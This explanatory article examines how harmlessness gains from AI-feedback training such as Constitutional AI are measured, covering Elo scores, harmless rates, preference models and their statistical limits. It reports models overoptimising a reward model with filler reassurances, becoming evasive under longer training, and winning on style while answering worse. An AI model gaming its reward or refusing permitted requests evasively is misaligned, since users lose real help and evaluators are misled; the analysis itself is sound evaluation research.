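# Measuring harmlessness improvements from AI-feedback training

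## Training from AI feedback, and what a claim of greater harmlessness says

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by predicting the next word across a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further to answer requests usefully without causing harm. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same procedure, but another AI model makes some or all of the comparisons. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic published in December 2022 as a way to train a model to be harmless.

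Developers who train models with AI feedback often report that the models become more harmless. How informative these reports are depends on what the training rewards and the method used to compare the models.

### From human feedback to AI feedback

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the human version in detail. Crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks, chat with a model and see two candidate responses at each turn. In one set of conversations they ask for help and pick the more helpful response. In another they try to provoke bad behaviour and pick the more harmful one. A second language model, the preference model, then learns from these choices to give any response a score r. The training fits the scores so that their difference predicts the choice:

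P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores mean even odds, and if A scores one point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. In the last step, the model being trained, called the policy, writes responses and receives the preference model's scores as rewards. Training then makes higher-scoring responses more likely.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes RLAIF in statistical terms as replacing the probability that a human prefers a response with the probability that an AI model does. RLAIF is attractive mostly because it saves money. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimates that AI labels are more than ten times cheaper than human ones. But AI labels may bring a different kind of error. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common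 rule of thumb that human feedback has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. The noise comes from people disagreeing from case to case, and the bias from a model's tendency to repeat its own mistakes.

### The Constitutional AI pipeline

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful and that typically gave harmful answers to harmful requests. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw out such answers. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of them during red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output to test it), and a language model generated the rest.

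The researchers followed each response with an instruction to criticise it, for example by naming anything unethical, racist or illegal in it, and then an instruction to rewrite it to address the criticism. In their worked example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app, then notes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and finally rewrites its response to advise against it. Each pair of instructions counts as one principle. The researchers wrote sixteen principles and ran four rounds of criticism and revision per prompt, drawing a principle at random for each round. They then trained a fresh model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful responses to keep it useful. They found that the critiques were often inaccurate, but that the first revision usually removed most of the harm.

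In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model from the first stage writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, both responses and one principle from another list of sixteen, and answers a multiple-choice question with (A) or (B). The researchers use the probabilities it assigns to the two letters as the label, so a doubtful case might enter the data as 60 to 40 instead of 1 to 0. They trained one preference model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful response. The rest of the procedure is the same as in RLHF.

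AI feedback replaced human labelling of harm, but people still labelled helpfulness. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples that the feedback model saw, and nearly a quarter of the harmful prompts.

Later versions differ in detail. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) treats Constitutional AI as a variant of RLAIF structured by an explicit list of principles. Lee and colleagues dropped the critiques and revisions and used a general-purpose model as the labeller. They had it compare each pair of responses twice, reversing the order the second time, because such models tend to favour a response for its position. They also tested a variant without a preference model on summaries and helpful dialogue, in which the labeller scored each response from 1 to 10 during training.

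The approach is still in use. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative, follows principles that its developers derived from Swiss constitutional values. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic says that Claude uses the document to produce training data for future versions, including rankings of possible responses.

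### What counts as harmless

These papers take their definition of harmlessness from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). A harmless assistant is not offensive or discriminatory, openly or by implication. It politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and ideally recognises disguised requests for such help. It takes care with advice that could have serious consequences. Askell and colleagues add that what people consider harmful varies with culture and context.

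In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues reduce this to harming the user and helping with a user's harmful aims. Reckless medical advice is an example of the first. The wifi instructions are an example of the second, and the user may be entirely satisfied with them because the harm falls on the neighbour.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let the people attacking the model decide what it meant. Those people were 324 crowdworkers in the United States, and about 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks. The resulting data supplied many of the prompts for Constitutional AI, so much of the early evidence on harmlessness rests on the intuitions of a fairly small group.

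Harmlessness is easy to confuse with helpfulness, which is how well a response does what the user asked. The two conflict when a request is harmful. In their RLHF paper, Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at judging the other.

A polite answer can still be harmful, for example if it contains working instructions for a burglary. AI-feedback training can blur the difference between politeness and harmlessness. One of the feedback model's principles is to choose the most thoughtful, respectful and cordial answer, with no mention of harm. When the researchers trained too long, the policy began to add phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to red-team prompts. A rater who likes a warm tone could easily count some of these phrases as harmlessness.

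Evasiveness causes the most trouble for measurement. An evasive response, such as "I can't answer that", avoids a sensitive request without engaging with it or explaining why. It does no harm in the sense above, and Bai and colleagues thought it would probably be enough for a very good harmlessness score. Ganguli and colleagues found that, at every size, the hardest models to attack were those that generated sixteen responses and showed only the ones a preference model ranked least harmful, and that these models tended to be harmless by being evasive. Constitutional AI was partly an attempt to train a model that explains its refusals.

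### The five parts of a harmlessness claim

To check a claim that model B is more harmless than model A, or to compare it with another such claim, a reader needs to know the baseline (what model A is), the prompts, the judge, the judge's criterion, and the statistic used to summarize the judgements.

The choice of prompts affects a harmlessness comparison because almost any two models will tie on benign requests, such as one for a lasagne recipe. Even among harder prompts, the choice can reverse a finding. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found, on a fixed set of test questions, that giving a plain language model examples of good conduct was an effective safety measure. But when Ganguli and colleagues had people attack the models in live conversation, it was not significantly harder to get harmful responses from the model with the examples than from the one without.

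Bai and colleagues compared their own labels with those of their crowdworkers on about 320 pairs of responses and found agreement of about 63%, which they called poor. Chance would give 50%. The two groups could plausibly disagree about which of two models is better.

Suppose a user asks how to read a former partner's email without being noticed. Model A produces "I can't answer that." Model B produces a paragraph with a warning that this is illegal and a serious intrusion, a suggestion to see a lawyer if the messages matter to a dispute, and a passing remark that many people never change their old passwords.

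- If the criterion is which response gives less help with the harmful aim, A wins, because it gives none.
- If the criterion is to prefer the response that explains its objection whenever both are about equally harmless, B wins, provided the judge thinks the remark about passwords trivial.
- Now keep the first criterion and change the judge. A specialist in account security reads the remark as a usable hint and picks A. A crowdworker who takes it for common knowledge sees no difference in help, has to choose anyway, and picks B because it reads better.

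Bai and colleagues used different criteria for judging harmlessness in two papers. For their RLHF paper, they asked workers which response was more harmless. For *Constitutional AI*, they told workers to prefer the thoughtful response to the evasive one when both were similarly harmless, and the measured gap between their helpful-only model and their model trained for harmlessness on human feedback became much smaller. They attributed this mainly to the new instruction, but they had also switched to a different company's workers, so the size of the instruction's effect is uncertain.

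The choice of statistic can also determine which model looks less harmful. Suppose raters grade 100 responses from each model from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very harmful). Model A has ten responses graded 1, model B has three graded 4, and all the rest are graded 0. B has a larger share of harmless responses (97% against 90%) but a worse average grade (0.12 against 0.10). Someone worried about rare disasters would want the average, or better still the worst cases, while someone worried about routine unpleasantness might prefer the share.

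Two published claims look rather different once all five parts are on the table:

| Part | Bai and colleagues, *Constitutional AI* | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | First-stage model, helpful-only model, and model trained on human feedback | Supervised model, and model trained on human feedback |
| Prompts | New conversations in which crowdworkers try to provoke harm | Held-out conversations from Anthropic's harmlessness data |
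| Judge | Crowdworkers | Human evaluators |
| Criterion | Less harmful; if similar, less evasive | Harmless or harmful, each response on its own |
| Statistic | Relative score fitted to pairwise choices | Share of responses rated harmless |

Lee and colleagues' reason for the last row was that many of the responses were equally safe, which made them hard for evaluators to rank.

### Three baselines, three questions

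Some comparisons measure the effect of training against the model as it was before that training. This baseline may be a plain pretrained model or one with supervised training only, and the choice determines which stages of training the measured gain covers. In *Constitutional AI*, reinforcement learning starts from the model already trained on revisions, so a gain over that model excludes any improvement from the revisions.

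A helpful-only model is an easier baseline to beat. RLHF has made it good at following instructions, including dangerous ones, and Bai and colleagues suspect that it becomes more willing to help with dangerous requests as training continues. If a model trained with AI feedback is less harmful than this baseline, the feedback has removed harm that training for helpfulness alone leaves in or adds. This is a fair test of a method meant to make a helpful model harmless, but it gives no reason to prefer AI feedback to human feedback, because models trained on human harmlessness labels also beat this baseline.

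To compare AI feedback with human feedback, researchers have to use a baseline model trained on human feedback about harm, and the rest of the training should be the same. *Constitutional AI* includes such a model, and crowdworkers judged the AI-feedback models more harmless. But only the AI-feedback models had been through critique and revision, and the human labels dated from the period when workers rewarded evasive answers. Lee and colleagues are therefore right that the paper did not directly compare human with AI feedback.

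Their own experiment comes closer, since they kept the pipeline fixed and changed only who labelled the pairs. Evaluators rated 64% of responses harmless for the supervised model, 76% for the one trained on human feedback and 88% for the one trained on AI feedback. The gain from AI feedback is therefore 24 points over the supervised model, or 12 over the model trained on human feedback. The 12-point gain was measured against only one set of human labels, the crowdworker data that Bai and colleagues had collected for their RLHF paper. Labels from careful experts working to a written standard might have been harder to beat.

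Existing measures specify the five parts differently. They include relative scores from crowdworkers' comparisons, ratings of single responses, classifiers that flag toxic language, the share of attacks that succeed, and tests of what a model refuses. Liu and colleagues observe that many benchmarks now rely on AI judges because human evaluation is expensive. An AI model may therefore both supply the training feedback and judge the result, possibly missing the same problems both times.

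## Elo scores from crowdworkers' comparisons

The best-known evidence that AI feedback makes a model more harmless is a set of Elo scores. The Elo system, first used to rank chess players, turns the results of many games into one number per player. The larger the gap between two players' numbers, the more often the higher-rated player should win. For language models, a game is a pair of responses, and a crowdworker picks the winner.

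### How a comparison test runs

Bai and colleagues set out the procedure in their RLHF paper, and researchers at Anthropic have reused it since. A harmlessness test goes like this:

1. A crowdworker writes a message meant to provoke a harmful response, such as a request for help with planning a bank robbery.
2. Two models each write one response, and the worker sees both.
3. The worker picks one, which counts as a win for the model that wrote it.
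4. The conversation continues from the chosen response. The worker writes another message and both models respond again.

In the RLHF data, a conversation typically yielded about four comparisons. Workers write their own messages, so they can exploit any weakness that the last response revealed. However, *Constitutional AI* describes the test conversations as distinct from the training conversations but similar in distribution, so a high score shows resistance to the kind of attack that the developers had prepared for.

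From the second turn on, both models respond to the same conversation history, which may contain only one model's responses. Suppose a worker asks how to pick a neighbour's lock, and model A gives tips while model B refuses. If the worker continues from A's response, B has to continue a conversation containing lock-picking tips it would not have given. The test compares single responses to a shared history, and a whole conversation with either model might go differently.

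In early trials for the RLHF paper, Bai and colleagues noticed that workers sometimes got confused when they had to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful response, which often caused errors in the data. Workers in the Constitutional AI test had the same task.

### From win rates to scores

If model A's Elo score is d points above model B's, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

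P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 64%. Other gaps work out as follows:

| Gap in Elo points | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 22 | 53% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A win rate p corresponds to an Elo gap of d = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)), so a 60% win rate means a gap of about 70 points. With more than two models, researchers choose the scores that best fit all the observed win rates. If A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, and B wins 60% of its comparisons with C, the fitted scores put A about 141 points above C. This gives A a predicted win rate of 69% against C, even if nobody has compared the two.

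A preference model's score r is the same kind of quantity in different units. The formula that links r to people's choices has e where the Elo formula has 10, and it does not divide by 400. Setting the two equal gives

d = (400 / ln 10) × (r_A − r_B) ≈ 174 × (r_A − r_B)

One point of preference-model score is therefore worth about 174 Elo points.

The conversion makes it easy to report Elo scores that aren't based on human judgments. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) use a preference model trained on AI feedback to produce Elo scores for how well models avoid traits such as a stated desire for power. Other Elo scores in the paper come from crowdworkers. The two kinds of scores can differ. When Bai and colleagues tracked helpfulness during RLHF training, the crowdworkers' Elo scores did not match the preference model's predictions.

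Only differences between Elo scores are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary. These differences don't measure how serious a harm is. Choosing a refusal over a working recipe for poison counts as one win, as does choosing a polite response over a slightly rude one. Workers could indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues used this only to drop the weakest preferences from their datasets, and counted the rest equally.

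Careless workers shrink the Elo gaps between models. Suppose attentive workers would prefer model A to model B in 80% of comparisons, which is a gap of 241 points. If workers instead choose at random in a fifth of the comparisons, A's win rate drops to 74% and the gap to 182 points.

### What crowdworkers preferred in the Constitutional AI test

Bai and colleagues collected 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness. These covered 24 snapshots, copies of a model saved at different points in training. The models had up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

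The helpful-only model scored lowest on harmlessness of the four main types. The first-stage model, trained on revised responses, came next, followed by the model trained on human feedback about harm. The models trained with AI feedback scored highest, and Bai and colleagues call them significantly more harmless than all the others. In one variant, the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing between responses. The policy trained on those choices seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the policy trained on choices made without written reasoning.

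A model could score well on harmlessness by refusing everything, so the helpfulness scores matter too. Bai and colleagues plotted harmlessness against helpfulness for the largest models. The models trained on human feedback showed a trade-off between the two. The models trained on AI feedback were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. The first-stage model was less helpful than either model trained with RLHF.

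The researchers also tracked the scores over the course of training. The AI-feedback models scored very well on harmlessness with little loss of helpfulness. Both kinds of RLHF model lost harmlessness points in the later stages, which is unsurprising for a model trained only to be helpful but odd for one whose training explicitly rewarded harmlessness. The workers' instructions about which responses to prefer explain the second decline.

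### How far chance could move the scores

Each snapshot's Elo score has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of roughly 13 points, assuming the researchers spread the comparisons evenly and the models are closely matched. Each comparison involves two snapshots, so 8,135 comparisons give 16,270 appearances, or about 680 per snapshot. A win rate based on 680 comparisons has a standard error of 0.5/√680, or 1.9 percentage points, and near a 50% win rate, each percentage point is worth about 7 Elo points.

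Both snapshots' scores have sampling error, and the standard error of the gap between them is about 19 points. A gap must therefore exceed roughly 37 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. A gap of that size means the higher-rated snapshot wins about 55% of comparisons between the two.

The estimate assumes an even spread, win rates near 50%, opponents whose scores are known exactly, and independent comparisons. Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because comparisons from one conversation share a worker, a topic and a history. If each conversation yielded four identical comparisons, there would be only a quarter as much information, and the standard error would double to about 27 points. The real standard error is probably between the original estimate and this figure.

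The scores may also depend on who the workers were. Early in the RLHF project, about 20 people produced some 80% of Bai and colleagues' data. If the later test relied as heavily on a few people, their tastes would shift the scores, and more comparisons from the same people would not correct this. The broad ordering of the model types is more reliable than any single score, since chance is unlikely to produce a steady trend across several snapshots.

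### The instruction about evasive responses

An invented example shows how much the new instruction, to prefer the less evasive of two similarly harmless responses, can move a score.

Suppose crowdworkers compare responses from the human-feedback model and the helpful-only model 100 times. In 60 of these comparisons, the helpful-only model gives a harmful response and loses. In the other 40, both responses are harmless, but the human-feedback model's is evasive.

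- **Without the instruction**, workers may feel that the evasive response is the safest choice. If they pick it in 30 of the 40 cases, the human-feedback model wins 90 comparisons and leads by 382 Elo points.
- **With the instruction**, workers pick the other response in all 40 cases. The human-feedback model wins 60 comparisons and leads by 70 points.

The lead shrinks by more than 300 points even though neither model's responses have changed. Bai and colleagues think something similar happened in their test, where the instruction probably lowered the human-feedback model's score and raised the helpful-only model's. They also suspect that the human-feedback model became more evasive as training went on, which would explain the late drop in its score.

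Elo scores from the RLHF paper and *Constitutional AI* are not comparable, because the instructions, the workers and the pretrained models all changed between the two tests. Scores can shift even when the instructions stay the same. In the RLHF paper, Bai and colleagues reported smaller gaps between models than Askell and colleagues had found in a similar comparison in 2021. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but added that the workers might have changed, or might have come to expect more after talking mostly to better models.

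### Whether the new rule favoured the new method

A sceptic could say that the researchers changed the standard to favour Constitutional AI. They designed the method to produce a model that is never evasive, and then had workers mark evasive models down. The rival model was trained on labels that probably rewarded evasion, so workers penalised it for behaviour it had been trained to produce.

Bai and colleagues give two main reasons for the instruction. They think a safe model should be transparent about its reasoning and decisions, and they expect a model that explains its refusals to be more compatible with helpfulness. Their earlier assistant could give evasive responses for the rest of a conversation after an objectionable question. These are good reasons to want a less evasive model, but weaker reasons to count evasiveness in a score called harmlessness, especially as Bai and colleagues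 describe evasive responses as "completely harmless".

The objection applies to some comparisons more than others. The helpful-only model mostly complies with requests, and the first-stage model was trained on revised responses that were rarely evasive. The instruction should therefore have made little difference when crowdworkers compared AI-feedback models with either of these, and the AI-feedback models' lead in those comparisons probably reflects a real reduction in harm.

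The AI-feedback models' lead over the human-feedback model is harder to interpret. Another model graded responses for harmfulness from 0 to 4, and by that measure the human-feedback model became steadily less harmful during training, even though its Elo score fell in the later stages. At least part of that fall must come from the penalty for evasion. The Elo results support the claim that workers preferred the AI-feedback model once explained refusals counted in its favour, but they do not establish that it was less harmful than the human-feedback model.

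The earlier rule was also biased, because it let workers reward a model for saying nothing useful. A cleaner test would ask the same workers two questions about each pair: which response is more harmful, with ties allowed, and which is more evasive. Readers could then weigh harmfulness against evasiveness.

Results from Kundu and colleagues suggest that the instruction penalises evasive models whatever feedback they were trained on. They trained three models of 175 billion parameters from the same partly trained helpful-only model:

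- The first learned from AI feedback based on the original harmlessness principles, plus human feedback on helpfulness.
- The second had the same kind of helpfulness data, but its AI feedback came from principles that asked what is best for humanity.
- The third learned only from AI feedback about what is best for humanity.

Crowdworkers found the second model nearly as helpful and harmless as the first, even though its AI feedback came from questions about traits such as power-seeking and did not directly address conventional harms such as insults or advice on breaking the law. The third model matched the first on harmlessness after 250 training steps, but with further training it became evasive and its harmlessness Elo dropped.

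The models ranked differently on the 0 to 4 harmfulness score, where the third appeared the most harmless and the first the least. Kundu and colleagues attribute the difference to evasiveness, which workers were told to mark down when both responses were harmless but which the harmfulness score may reward. The instruction therefore lowered an AI-feedback model's Elo score too. This counters the objection that the instruction favours AI feedback as such, but confirms that it can change which model ranks first.

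### Opponents, cycles and the order of comparisons

The Elo formula assumes that one number per model is enough to predict the result of every comparison. If that is wrong, a model's score depends on which models it is compared with. An evasive model may easily beat a helpful-only model that keeps giving harmful responses, but lose to any model that refuses with an explanation. Its score would then be higher in a test with mostly helpful-only snapshots than in one with mostly AI-feedback snapshots.

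The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive: if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. The instruction about evasiveness can violate this assumption. Suppose A is very evasive and slightly safer than B, while B is a little evasive and slightly safer than C, which never evades. Workers who think A and B are similarly harmless pick B because it is less evasive, and they pick C over B for the same reason. But they may notice the larger difference in harm between A and C, and then they pick A.

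Elo scores cannot describe a cycle in which crowdworkers prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A. If each model wins 60% of its comparisons with one rival and loses 60% with the other, and all pairs are compared equally often, the best fit gives all three the same score, which wrongly predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Collecting and publishing the win rate for each pair would reveal the cycle. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) also warn that rankings can be unreliable unless people have compared every pair of models.

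Most of their paper concerns a problem with the traditional way of computing Elo, which updates the ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings move. With K at 16, a single win between two equally rated models puts the winner 16 points ahead. Recent games count for more than old ones, which makes sense for chess players because they improve and decline, but a finished language model's ability is fixed.

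Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models and reshuffled their order. The ratings were stable when the better model won at least 60% of the time. When the models were nearly equal, a single ordering could rank the worse one higher, and a higher K-factor made this problem worse. Averaging over at least 100 orderings made the ratings much more stable.

This criticism largely does not apply to the harmlessness tests described here, because Bai and colleagues and their successors fit scores to overall win rates, which do not depend on the order of the comparisons. Reshuffling also adds no evidence. In one of the simulations by Boubdir and colleagues, model B had a 51% chance of beating model C, yet the average over 100 orderings put C ahead by 19 points, presumably because C did better in the simulated comparisons by chance. When two models are this close, only more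 comparisons can show which is better.

### A 22-point gap

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, ran into this difficulty with real workers. They invited roughly 1,000 US adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and turned the most widely supported rules into a constitution. They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. Both models learned from AI feedback, so the experiment compares the constitutions and cannot show whether AI feedback reduces harm.

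Crowdworkers compared the model with the public constitution, the model with Anthropic's constitution, and Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial Anthropic model whose score the researchers set to zero. They made 500 comparisons for each pair of models. On harmlessness, the model with the public constitution scored 0.0 ± 8.9 and the model with Anthropic's constitution scored 22.0 ± 8.9. The researchers label this row "harmfulness" in a table, but they call it harmlessness in the text and treat the higher score as better.

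A gap of 22 points means the higher-rated model should win about 266 of 500 comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the difference "only just statistically significant". If 8.9 is the standard error of each score, even that seems to overstate the result, because the standard error of the gap combines both errors and is √(8.9² + 8.9²), or 12.6 points. A separate calculation from the number of comparisons, with all three pairs fitted together, gives about 13.

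The gap is therefore about 1.7 standard errors wide, with a 95% range of roughly −3 to 47 points. It would not reach the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction, but would just pass a one-sided test. Neither test accounts for comparisons that come from the same conversation, and doing so would widen the range. Huang and colleagues' broader conclusion, that people found little difference between the models, fits the numbers better.

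The two models behaved differently despite this result. On a benchmark of social stereotypes, the model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories. It was also more likely to actively discourage users who made harmful requests, while the other model tended to refuse to engage. An instruction about evasiveness could have shifted the Elo gap in either direction, depending on whether workers classed those refusals as evasive.

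It is uncertain whether any developer has published a crowdworker harmlessness Elo score for a model released in 2025 or 2026. Developers would have good reason to stop publishing these scores. As models improve, more of the pairs contain two harmless responses, and crowdworkers increasingly choose between them based on tone, detail and how well each model explains its refusal. Two models could then have very different Elo scores even though both almost never cause harm.

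## Absolute ratings by people and by models trained on their ratings

An absolute rating records whether a single response is harmful, or how harmful it is, without comparing it to another. Absolute ratings can show how often a model causes harm, which Elo scores cannot.

Two models can have very different Elo scores but the same harmless rate, which is the share of responses that raters call harmless. Suppose models A and B each face 100 attacks. In 70 cases, A gives a working burglary plan and B gives a slightly vaguer one, which crowdworkers prefer. Both models refuse in the other 30, and workers split those evenly. B wins 85 comparisons and leads by about 301 Elo points, but both models have a harmless rate of 30%. Now suppose both models refuse all 100 times, and workers prefer B's refusal in 85 cases because it is warmer. B leads by the same 301 points, and both harmless rates are 100%.

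With absolute ratings, the harmless rate depends on where each rater draws the line between harmful and harmless. Comparisons avoid this problem because a strict rater and a lenient rater may agree that A's response is worse than B's even if they disagree about whether either one is harmful. Yes-or-no ratings also don't show how severe the harm is, and neither do wins in a comparison.

### The 12-point gap between AI and human feedback

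Lee and colleagues measured a harmless rate of 88% for the policy trained on AI feedback, 76% for the one trained on human feedback and 64% for the supervised baseline.

Across all three of their tasks (summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue), Lee and colleagues collected ratings on about 2,000 prompts. Each prompt had about three responses, and three people rated each response, which makes some 18,000 ratings. They do not break this total down by task, so a confidence interval for the 12-point gap requires an assumption about the number of harmlessness prompts, n. If the two policies' results are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is

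√(0.88 × 0.12/n + 0.76 × 0.24/n) = √(0.288/n)

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The harmlessness test split held roughly 670 prompts, which is also a third of the 2,000, and with that many prompts the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 16 points. With only 200 prompts it would run from about 5 to 19, and it excludes zero as long as evaluators saw more than about 77. Both policies responded to the same prompts, which usually narrows the interval further, and Lee and colleagues found the gap statistically significant in a paired test.

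Response length is also an unlikely explanation. Lee and colleagues estimated what each rate would have been if the responses had matched the baseline's average length, and got 91%, 78% and 64%.

Other features of the experiment limit how far the 88% generalizes. The prompts came from the test split of the Anthropic dataset, and the comparisons and training prompts came from its training split. The policies had therefore not seen the test prompts, but they had trained on the same kind of attacks, written by the same pool of crowdworkers. The conversations were also fixed, so no attacker could adapt to a policy's weaknesses. A different kind of attack might succeed more than 12% of the time, and an ordinary user would presumably get harmful responses much less often.

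Lee and colleagues also trained separate policies for helpful and harmless dialogue, and they report only the harmless rate for the harmless one. Evaluators chose only between "harmless" and "harmful", so they could not mark down evasive responses, and a policy that refused every request would have scored 100%. The 12-point gap is good evidence that the AI-feedback policy produced fewer harmful responses to these prompts, but the policy could have done so partly by becoming less useful.

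Harmless rates also become less informative as models improve. If one model had a rate of 99.5% and another had 99%, evaluators would need to rate about 2,300 responses from each for the difference to barely reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Predicting the attacker's own rating

People cannot rate every snapshot of a model during training, so researchers sometimes train another model to predict people's ratings. *Constitutional AI* uses such a model to score harmfulness from 0 to 4.

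The ratings came from red teaming of the kind Ganguli and colleagues describe. At the end of each conversation, the crowdworker rated how successful they had been at making the assistant say something bad, from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Bai and colleagues then trained a language model to predict this rating from the full conversation. They hand-picked 64 held-out red-team prompts, generated 256 responses to each from every snapshot, and averaged the predicted ratings.

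By this measure, the helpful-only model became more harmful during training, while both AI-feedback models and the model trained on human feedback about harm became steadily less harmful. These results do not depend on the instruction about evasion, and they support the claim that AI feedback, like human feedback, reduced harm.

Bai and colleagues warn that the scores may not be well calibrated, because workers may have been biased in how they used the scale. One person's 2 might be another's 4, and a few dozen people produced most of the attacks. The same model scored every snapshot on the same prompts, so a standard that was consistently too strict or too lenient would affect all snapshots similarly. The direction of each trend is therefore more trustworthy than the level of any score.

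The model's training also makes intermediate scores hard to interpret. Training minimised the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, which pushes the model toward predicting the average rating. In Ganguli and colleagues' data, ratings cluster at 0 and 4. If half the workers would rate a conversation 0 and the other half 4, the best prediction is 2, even though nobody thinks the response is moderately harmful. A fall in the average score from 2 to 1 could mean that responses became milder or that fewer attacks succeeded outright.

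Each snapshot produced 16,384 responses, so chance variation in the responses hardly matters, but there were only 64 prompts. If the average score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error from the choice of prompts is 1/√64, or about 0.13, however many responses the researchers generate. They also picked the prompts by hand, so the standard error does not measure how well the prompts represent attacks in general.

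Some of the original ratings were probably wrong too. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their workers knew enough chemistry or weaponry to judge instructions for making methamphetamine or a bomb. A worker might rate an attack as very successful because the attacked model gave confident but useless instructions, and a model trained on such ratings would learn to treat those instructions as dangerous. Ganguli and colleagues also asked workers directly how harmful and how actionable the responses were, but saw no clear signal in the answers and did not report them.

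### Preference models as measuring tools

A preference model also assigns a number to a single response, but a high score means only that people would probably prefer the response to a lower-scoring one, not that the response is harmless.

Bai and colleagues used preference models trained only on human feedback to measure the critiques and revisions in the first stage of Constitutional AI. No AI judgements of harm had gone into these preference models, which makes them a reasonably independent check. They found that:

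- Scores for harmlessness rose with each of the four revisions, while scores from a preference model trained only on helpfulness fell.
- Using more constitutional principles made no significant difference to the harmlessness scores.
- Writing a critique before each revision improved the scores for small models, but made little difference for large ones.

More evasion could in principle raise these scores too, but it is an unlikely explanation here, because the revised responses were rarely evasive.

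A more serious problem is that preference-model scores become less reliable as they rise. In their RLHF paper, Bai and colleagues checked calibration by grouping pairs of responses by the difference in their scores, then counting how often people had preferred the higher-scoring response. A gap of two points, for instance, should mean that people prefer the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. The predictions were accurate on data like the training data, but the preference models failed significantly when RLHF pushed the policy towards much higher scores.

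This likely has two causes. The training data contain few comparisons between two excellent responses, so the preference model has little to learn from at the top of its range. Reinforcement learning also favors whatever raises the score, including responses that the preference model overrates. At the top of the range, people might prefer a response scored two points higher only 60% of the time.

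Only the first reason applies to the revisions, because nobody had trained the revising model to maximise these scores. Even so, Bai and colleagues advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". The improvement from the original response to the first revision is the most credible, since it starts from low scores and matches what the researchers saw when they read the responses. The later gains were at higher scores and were harder to notice when reading.

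The second reason matters more when researchers score a policy with the kind of preference model used to train it, as Ganguli and colleagues did with their RLHF models. Larger RLHF models were clearly harder to attack according to the preference model's scores, but the attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The attackers' ratings are noisy and may have missed a real improvement. But the RLHF models had been trained to maximise scores from a preference model trained on the same comparisons, and Ganguli and colleagues note that such models should do well on this measure by design. A measurement based on human feedback can therefore still be circular if the same feedback is used to train both the policy and the model that scores it.

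### More wins, fewer satisfactory responses

*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) collected relative and absolute ratings of the same responses, and the two kinds of rating moved in opposite directions. The Tencent researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter model with feedback from ChatGPT. About 20 people then evaluated its responses to 240 Chinese prompts in 12 categories, without knowing which model had written each response.

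The evaluators chose which of two responses they preferred, with ties allowed, and marked each response as satisfactory or not. A satisfactory response had to be honest, harmless and actually helpful. Li and colleagues call ordinary training on AI feedback "basic RLAIF", and tested it at three stages:

| Model | Satisfactory responses | Win ratio against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.92% | 50% |
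| Basic RLAIF, early | 62.50% | 51.45% |
| Basic RLAIF, middle | 58.33% | 58.13% |
| Basic RLAIF, late | 54.58% | 54.37% |
| HRLAIF | 65.00% | 56.87% |

By the middle of training, people preferred the basic RLAIF model's responses to the starting model's, but its satisfaction rate had fallen by 4.58 percentage points. Li and colleagues read the responses and concluded that most of the wins came from better style in responses that were already satisfactory. For example, all the models correctly calculated the cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, but people preferred the trained models' answers because they showed the working. On other prompts, the extra detail introduced mistakes. The basic RLAIF model correctly continued a line of classical poetry, but then added an inaccurate description of the poem, which made the response unsatisfactory.

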